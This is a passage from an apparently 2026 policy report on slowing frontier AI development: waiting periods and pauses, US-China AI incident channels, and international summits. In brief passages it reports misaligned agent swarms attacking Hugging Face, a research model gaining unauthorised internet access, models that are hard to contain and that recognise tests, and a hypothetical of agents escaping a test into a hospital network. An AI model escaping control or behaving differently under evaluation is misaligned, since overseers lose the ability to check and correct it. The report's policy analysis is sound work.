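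In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had greatly accelerated the development of its successors since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a large group of misaligned agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast depends on capabilities continuing to rise quickly and alignment staying about as poor as it was in July. Someone who doubts both could still think the possibility serious enough to prepare for.

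Amodei proposed that each frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of progress, which antitrust law makes difficult without a government's help. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluator access. Amodei stressed that pacing means taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

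Altman agreed within hours. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply in which he promised that OpenAI would bring in similar evaluators. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed the general direction.

On September 20, eight days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted until October 1, as the company later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. On September 29, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms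 as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### The November plan

On November 24, Madison Mills reported for Axios that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. In internal tests, both companies had found it hard to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold models back.

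On November 30, Amodei disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that he wanted to use it to improve alignment and protect the model's weights. Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

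The rest of the essay outlines a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and pacing of frontier development as a whole. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. Under their proposal, developers would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. They want these limits even for well-behaved systems, because a system far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

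### Five ways to slow down

These leaders support "pacing", but the word covers very different measures. The table compares the main proposals, including two that Amodei rejects.

| | What starts it | What ends it | Who decides | Who could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waiting period** | A developer finishes a much stronger model | Perhaps 60 to 90 days pass | Congress sets the length and a regulator enforces it | A developer that improves its models in many small steps |
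| **Power to block training** | A model's capabilities pass a threshold before its safeguards are ready | The developer shows that its safeguards have caught up | A government agency | A developer that hides its test results or trains abroad |
| **Pause by one company** | An incident, or the company's own judgement | The company is satisfied | The company | Rivals, because the pause does not bind them |
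| **General pause** | A law or an agreement between states | A deal on slower development, or the failure of talks | Governments | States that refuse to join, and secret projects |
| **Ban on superintelligence** | An act of Congress | Another act of Congress | Congress, with a new department | Developers abroad, and makers of systems just outside the definition |

The waiting period is meant to prevent runaway recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better one faster than the last. In *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* (Noahpinion), the economist Noah Smith says the biggest question in the debate is whether to curb such self-improvement. If each model built its own successor, a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six generations a year.

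Research would continue during the wait because the developer could still use its previous model. If the new model would double the speed of research, 90 days of work with the old model would take 45 days with the new one, so the developer would lose 45 days. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, the loss would be 81 days. The rule therefore slows a developer most when progress could become explosive, which is an advantage over a fixed limit on computing power.

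Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate and imagines that AI might reach a dangerous level in only six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, but if each model doubled the speed of research, they would delay progress by only 42 days. Under the same assumption, six 90-day waits would delay it by 270 days.

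A developer could weaken either version by training a series of slightly better models, none of which counted as "much stronger". It could also use the new model for safety research, which the 14-day rule permits, and then apply the results to make models more capable. Embedded evaluators might notice this, but they would need to understand the research well enough to tell whether it was meant to improve safety or capabilities.

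Amodei proposes a stricter power that would let the government block the training of models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It could take effect earlier than the suspension power in the FRONTIER Act, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also depend more on evaluations, which are less reliable when models recognise that they are being tested. Officials might block no new models if they accepted good test results, or every new model if they demanded convincing proof of alignment.

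A company can pause by itself within hours, without waiting for Congress. OpenAI's pause in September was sensible because the company had found a specific fault it could fix. But its rivals could continue, and OpenAI alone judged when to resume. *Coordinated Pausing*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a way to extend such a pause to other developers. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops certain work and the others, once notified, stop related work until adequate precautions are in place. The scheme has four versions. Developers could act voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, have one auditor test all their models, or follow a legal requirement. The legal version would best avoid the antitrust problem.

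A general pause would apply whether or not a particular model had failed a test. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first and because the world would lose the benefits.

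They disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it will take many years to become confident that superintelligent AI is aligned. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a domestic slowdown cannot be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is fair, and it concerns the most important part of the plan. If Lifland is right about the time required, a 90-day wait mainly gives time for diplomacy.

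The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Legislators have to define something that does not exist yet. Developers can build systems just outside a narrow list of precursors, while a broad list may cover products already on sale. The libertarian magazine Reason raised the second objection in the headline *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That would address the same danger as Amodei's waiting period, but with a prohibition instead of a delay.

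### Foreign rivals, incumbents and delayed benefits

If American developers lead their Chinese competitors by six months and a waiting period delays them by 45 days per generation, a competitor that ignored the rule would catch up after about four generations. This calculation may exaggerate the danger, because followers learn from the leaders' products and might slow down with them. Amodei would also keep export controls on advanced chips, which limit how fast China can train its own models. Developers would also need better security, since a thief who copied the weights could erase the whole lead at once. Even so, the objection is strong against any long slowdown that binds only American companies, though weak against a six-week delay.

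Sacks, now co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of the rules, but that the plan "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models" that businesses use. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in September Sacks had suggested that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, was "orchestrated". Coxon's resignation had set off the renewed debate.

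Sacks has a point about the fixed costs. A spending threshold like the one in the FRONTIER Act would spare small companies those costs, although VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify. The charge of capture does not fit the waiting period, which applies when a company advances the frontier, so it slows the leader and gives others a chance to catch up. A general pause would protect incumbents more, because nobody could overtake them while it lasted.

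Anthropic had listed its shares on November 19 in the largest initial public offering on record. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the share price rose on news of the delay. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise does not confirm suspicions of capture, but it does suggest that a short delay hurts a leading company less than executives sometimes fear.

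Slower progress also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If the benefits of advanced AI would otherwise last for a century, a one-year delay would lose about 1% of them. By that simple estimate, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing everything by more than one percentage point. But the delay would mostly hurt people who are ill now, some of whom would die waiting. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay that supports restraint, rightly accepts that such trade-offs could count against a particular slowdown even while a significant risk of misalignment remains. Most of these proposals would keep existing models available, so doctors and scientists could continue to use them.

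### When a pledge helps

Competing companies may also break their promises. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that another Anthropic proposal, for a global mechanism to slow or pause development, was not "a genuine call to slow down". In February, Anthropic had already abandoned its unconditional rule on holding back unsafe models.

The two-developer game shows when a public pledge can help anyway. With a payoff of 3 for racing alone, a developer slows down only if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will too. Suppose it is 60% confident, and the rival then pledges to slow down. Assume that a rival that intends to slow down always makes the pledge. If a rival that secretly intends to race would always make it too, confidence stays at 60% and the developer races. If a secret racer would make it only half the time, confidence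 rises to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 75%, and the developer slows down. The pledge changes the developer's decision as long as a secret racer would make it less than three-quarters of the time.

Embedded evaluators are therefore the most useful part of Amodei's September plan. A company that intends to race has less reason to promise restraint if outsiders can watch its training and reveal that it broke the promise. Publishing a pledge also adds a small penalty for racing, because it puts the company's reputation at stake. But if racing alone has a payoff of 5, a company that trusts the others to hold back will still race unless the penalty is large enough to change its choice. Amodei reached a similar conclusion in November: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

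### What developers had done by December

By early December 2026, OpenAI had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and stopped its most advanced training and evaluation for another 11 days. Anthropic had postponed its next pretraining run and begun working with embedded evaluators. These are more than promises, but the three delays total about ten weeks across two companies, whereas the 2023 letter had asked every laboratory to stop for six months. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic's delay changed, because large training runs sometimes start late for ordinary technical reasons.

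Both companies kept introducing models in the meantime, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. The 14-day wait applies to models Anthropic has not yet trained, as Gangwar (2026) explains in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. The longer waiting period and the government's power to block training remain proposals, and the White House accord is voluntary. No company has agreed to a general pause.

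VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement in the 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay. His second essay met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). The Democratic majorities that take over Congress in January may be more receptive. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill, but that Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

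## US-China talks on AI incidents and superintelligence

A slowdown that binds only American developers gives their Chinese rivals time to catch up, so most plans for pacing AI development eventually depend on some understanding between the US and Chinese governments. In 2026 the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, but neither commitment limits what anyone may build.

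### Before September

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California in November 2023, they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva the following May, where the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The two governments did not hold a second round under Biden.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a small concession, since neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision. The understanding also didn't cover computers that advise the human, so a leader who ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles would still formally be in control.

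Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it (Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). In July, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed on AI (Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus*, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face that month then gave both governments an example to discuss.

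### The September agreement

On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the two countries had established an AI dialogue. He said the United States had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

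AI is therefore part of the same talks as tariffs and farm exports. Bessent and He are senior enough to get quick answers from their presidents, but neither is a specialist in testing models, and a trade dispute could also interrupt the AI talks. The current trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Xi began a state visit to the United States three days later. Before the main talks on September 24, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also" (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). At the White House that day, however, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control" (The Business Times' *'Under human control'*, 2026). *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026)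 cites a Chinese account in which Xi told Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

Both governments announced the results at the end of the visit. The table compares the terms in the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), with those of China's State Council, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

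| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Communication channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) does not use the term. Trump uses it for AI in general, so the two accounts differ mostly in vocabulary. But if the channel covered only superintelligence in the stricter sense researchers use, there would be little to report through it today. An official who wanted to keep quiet about an accident could exploit the ambiguity.

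The two governments also described the purpose of the talks differently. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, warned that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

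### Shenzhen in November

Bessent explained the purpose of the dialogue in a speech on November 10, before the leaders met again. He said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but warned against illusions about their differences.

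Exchanging test methods could be useful even between rivals. If a Chinese laboratory learned how to detect a model that behaves well only when it is being watched, Americans would be safer too. Some methods are too sensitive to share. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen, for example, may itself contain instructions, so tests for loss of control are a better starting point.

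Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi both favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent announced a more specific result, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

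If both governments accept Bessent's version, it extends the 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to all major operations. But Bessent also spoke of "any military decisions", which would cover far more. A human can be "involved" by spending an hour on each target or by approving a hundred machine-selected targets with one click. Neither side has explained how the rule will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

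The Chinese foreign ministry's account records Xi calling for coordination to prevent AI security risks and Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November session. Both governments' accounts concern the leaders' conversation, which cannot replace a working meeting of people who test models.

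Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) treats the two leaders' remarks as contrasting approaches, and they do differ on global rules. A bilateral warning system can work despite that disagreement because it needs no global regulator. Trump's position is a much greater obstacle to a shared limit on development, which would need rules of some kind.

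### How an incident channel would work

Bessent has said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models. Public statements don't reveal who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). It is also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

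The definition of an incident matters most. If only threats to national security count, the attack on Hugging Face might not qualify, because the agents reached data belonging to a private company's customers. If every loss of control counted, OpenAI's tests alone would have sent more than 80 messages through the channel, and a duty officer in Beijing would soon stop reading them carefully. A sensible trigger would be a model acting outside its developer's control on computers in the other country, or seeming likely to do so soon.

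A warning also has to pass through several organizations. Suppose agents escape from a test in California and enter the network of a hospital in Shanghai. The developer has to notice and tell an American agency, which has to reach its Chinese counterpart, which then has to find the hospital. The first step could be the slowest, because the state laws give developers between three and 15 days to report most incidents. A fast line between the governments would help little if developers took even three days. China's cybersecurity rules already require network operators to report serious incidents within hours, but a laboratory might not think that an escaped test falls under them. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thinks private companies are what the plan is missing.

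The sender must then decide what to disclose. To stop the agents, the hospital would need to know which accounts and servers they use, which flaw they exploited and how to shut them down. It would not need the model's weights or training methods. Disclosing the flaw is risky because an intelligence service that learns of an unrepaired weakness in common software can use it elsewhere. The two governments could agree to tell the software's maker at the same time, so that it can start a repair and limit how long anyone could exploit the warning.

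Useful details also make a warning more believable. Suppose Chinese officials find AI agents in a power company's network, trace them to an American laboratory and consider an accident and an attack equally likely. Suppose also that Washington would send a detailed warning in 90% of accidents but in only 30% of attacks, because the details would help the victim defend itself. A warning would then lower the officials' estimate of the probability of an attack from 50% to 25%, while silence would raise it to about 88%.

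A government may say nothing about an incident because it doesn't know about it, especially if the developer is as slow to notice as OpenAI allegedly was with Hugging Face. If both sides expect the channel to work but domestic reporting is poor, this silence could make an accident look more like an attack than it would have with no channel. The recipient should be able to use the channel to ask questions, and the sender should be able to reply that it doesn't know yet.

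### Lessons from military hotlines

Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The line between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, was actually a teleprinter link. Written messages are harder to misunderstand than an interpreted phone call, and they give the recipient time to think. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft flying towards the fighting were going to help a US Navy ship, the *Liberty*, which Israeli forces had attacked.

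An AI channel could do the same for an intrusion that looks deliberate. However, Johnson knew where the aircraft were going because he commanded them, whereas private companies run the AI agents and may not know where the agents are. The incident may also continue after both governments understand what happened, since copies of a model can keep running on hijacked computers.

The rules on nuclear accidents are a closer precedent for a harm that spreads. In 1986, workers at a Swedish power plant detected radiation from the Chernobyl disaster before the Soviet Union announced it. A convention adopted later that year requires states to notify countries that an accident could affect, and to tell them where and when it happened and what was released. The convention works partly because radiation is easy to measure, so accidents are hard to hide, whereas an AI agent that uses stolen accounts may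 leave no such trace.

The United States and China have a poor record with direct lines. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from the Pentagon after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Refusing to talk can be a way of showing anger, so a line that depends on political approval is least reliable in a crisis. It would be better to give technical offices standing authority to send and receive warnings, and to make them practise, as operators in Washington and Moscow did by exchanging test messages every hour.

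At the September summit, the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw such steps as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That would be valuable because stability currently depends so much on the two leaders. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which gives little assurance about relations under their successors.

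Even a well-run channel cannot slow development, because alerts go out after something has gone wrong, and a laboratory can train a far more capable model without any incident. Harjani expects that "in terms of actually dialling back competition, little will change".

### Chips, copying and the American lead

Since October 2022, the United States has limited China's computing power by restricting exports of advanced AI chips. Bessent said in November that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy with a licence. He said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own supply.

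On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing anything. The timing suggests Washington sees no contradiction between restricting China's computing power and asking for its cooperation. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

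Beijing has less reason to see the two as compatible. It says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. A joint slowdown that began today would leave China behind, and the chip controls would help keep it there. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China sees Washington's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem.

In the two-player game from the first section, a player who values joint restraint at 4 slows down if it is more than two-thirds confident that the other will too. If China expects a slowdown to fix it in second place and values joint restraint at only 3, racing while the United States slows down is worth just as much. Slowing down is then never the better choice, however much China trusts the United States. If an offer such as gradual access to better chips raised the value of joint restraint back to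 4, China would again slow down if it were confident enough that the United States would too.

That offer would have a price. More computing power would help Chinese developers close the gap, and Amodei's plan relies on that gap to give American companies time for safety work. It therefore makes little sense to relax the controls in exchange for general statements about human control. Relaxing them in stages, in return for limits that outsiders could check, is a more defensible bargain, but it depends on methods of verification that don't yet fully exist. (Washington has also treated models themselves as exports, as it did in June when it cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable 5.)

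The two governments also argue about the copying of AI models. On September 8, twelve days before the New York talks, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. Distillation requires only a model's answers, not its weights. The agencies thought the Chinese government had probably known about the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless".

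If the accusation is true, the American lead is less secure than the chip controls suggest, which strengthens the case for an agreement. But the accusation also makes an agreement harder to reach, because American officials will hesitate to share evaluation methods with companies they accuse of theft. In September Trump played down the need to restrain AI because he worried about ceding America's edge, and argued that winning would help with the risks (ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Winning might reduce the risk that China misuses AI, but it would not reduce the risk that an American laboratory loses control of its own model.

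### China's official position on AI risk

Chinese official statements give some reason to think China might take part in a slowdown, though Americans who oppose one often assume it never would. Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, and repeated the point about human control in Washington and Shenzhen. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document revised in September 2025, already treated loss of control as a risk.

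In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further in an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*. Party officials read *Qiushi* for guidance on acceptable positions, so the essay makes it easier for them to raise the subject, though it does not commit the government to anything.

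On November 3, China's economic planning agency made a more practical announcement, promising to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. China already requires many companies to submit public AI services for security review, but those reviews have focused on politically sensitive content. A law requiring laboratories to test for loss of control and report failures would give China information to share through the incident channel.

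Chinese officials could call for restraint without fearing loss of control, because a country that is behind gains from rules that slow the leader. Another reason for caution is that Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. Still, the Party has a strong interest in not losing control of anything, and it has now published the warning for its own members as well as for foreigners. The evidence is good enough to justify testing China's position with a specific offer, but not to justify relying on that position.

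### Whether trust has to come first

Chen, who regarded the New York meeting as a success, believes that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University disagrees, and told Lim and Kok that a notification mechanism requires both countries to acknowledge that they are vulnerable, but does not require strategic trust. The countries could then use named contacts, categories of incident and emergency procedures to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis.

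Sun is right about warnings. A government that reports an accident reveals some embarrassing information but lowers the risk of retaliation, and it doesn't need to trust what the other side says. Harjani also calls the mechanism an easily achievable confidence-building measure, though he doubts that the two countries will use it effectively. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and they could agree on what counts as an incident and name the offices responsible without resolving any of their larger disputes.

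Chen's view fits restraint better. A country that stops training a powerful model gives up something valuable, and it loses badly if the other side secretly continues. But even restraint may not require trust in the ordinary sense. The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other, yet they were able to limit their nuclear arsenals because each could count the other's missile silos from space.

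Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, has proposed going beyond a hotline to a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Agreeing on the signs in advance has a clear advantage, since governments would not have to argue about what is dangerous in the middle of an emergency. A shared sign might be a model that escapes its test environment, or AI that doubles the speed of AI research. (Anthropic says that it has already met a threshold of the second kind, so a pact that used it would require action almost at once.)

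A pact between the United States and China would be hard to enforce because no court or police force stands above them, so each would have to enforce it against the other. Washington could threaten tighter chip controls, and Beijing could threaten to cut supplies of rare earths, the metals that many electronics manufacturers need. But both governments already use these threats in trade disputes, and a penalty deters violations only if a country can count on avoiding it by complying. To make enforcement credible, the two countries would have to reserve some economic penalties solely for violations of the pact, and neither has offered to do so.

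## AI summits, the United Nations and shared scientific assessment

A bargain between the United States and China would give no say to some 190 other countries whose citizens face many of the same risks. Since 2023, governments have tried to include more countries through summits and, more recently, the United Nations. These efforts have produced a widely shared description of the risks and several new institutions, but no binding limit on any developer.

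### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* (2026), Tony Oweke, who previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, credits the declaration with giving governments a shared vocabulary for frontier risks.

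At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU promised to work on common thresholds for severe risks in time for the next summit. China attended but did not sign. Ten countries and the EU also agreed to set up a network of government AI safety institutes, and 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no such thresholds. *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (Fuelle and Lang, 2025) describes it as the point where governments turned from safety to adoption. President Emmanuel Macron called for "innovation and acceleration", and Vice President JD Vance said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vance mainly objected to regulation, while the British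 government said the text lacked practical detail on governance and did not adequately address national security.

India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and used it to give more weight to the Global South (loosely, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). More than 80 countries endorsed the closing declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. The declaration dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI and put no duties on developers, which probably explains why so many countries could endorse it.

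Oweke concludes that the summits have mobilised attention and money but struggled to turn promises into lasting results. One reason is that each host sets the agenda, so a new host can quietly drop what the last one started, as happened with the Seoul thresholds. Switzerland will hold the next summit in 2027, and early signs in June suggested a return to safety and security. The attack on Hugging Face the following month must have strengthened the case for that focus.

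### The International AI Safety Report

The most durable result of the Bletchley Park summit may be the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

About a hundred independent experts contribute, and an advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries and international organisations comments on drafts. Bengio and the writers have the final say over the text, so no government can veto a sentence. Where experts disagree, the writers set out the competing views instead of looking for wording that everyone can accept. They make no policy recommendations.

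The 2026 edition found that capabilities were rising quickly but unevenly. Models that could solve olympiad mathematics still failed at some simple tasks. Several developers had added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. Models were also getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, and there was still little evidence on how well safeguards work in practice. The United States backed the first edition but not this one.

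Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) summarises a July meeting of policy specialists. Participants saw growing international agreement about the risks, partly because Bengio's report and a newer UN report largely overlap. That overlap is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, since Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. Participants also observed that Chinese AI law now includes the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk from Bengio's report, which is stronger evidence.

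### The network of government institutes

The institutes in the network test models themselves. When the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, its members were the EU and nine countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the statement in Seoul but were not among the nine countries, and neither was China.

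American, British and Singaporean testers ran the first joint exercise on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They found that small differences in how each laboratory set up a test could change the result. A later exercise covered AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud in several languages. Consistent testing matters because an agreement that relied on test results would not work if two governments could run the same test and get different answers.

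The institutes have removed "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the American one became CAISI in June 2025. That December, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new names fit a narrower focus on measurement and national security. That focus has probably helped the network survive a hostile period in Washington. The network still has no power over developers, and because China was not a founding member, it can do less to build trust between the two leading AI powers.

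### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created by consensus a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly no longer had consensus in February 2026, when it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

The panel's members come from 37 countries. Eight are from Africa, and the United States and China have two each. They serve in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. Oweke recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have more influence over the panel, which rich countries fiercely resisted. Nearly everyone wanted to keep the panel independent of technology companies, yet four of its members work mainly for large American ones. The founding resolution left the panel to write its own procedures.

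The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) completed its first report in three months. It warned of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. This rule made the speed possible, but readers can't tell whether one member or ten objected to a particular finding.

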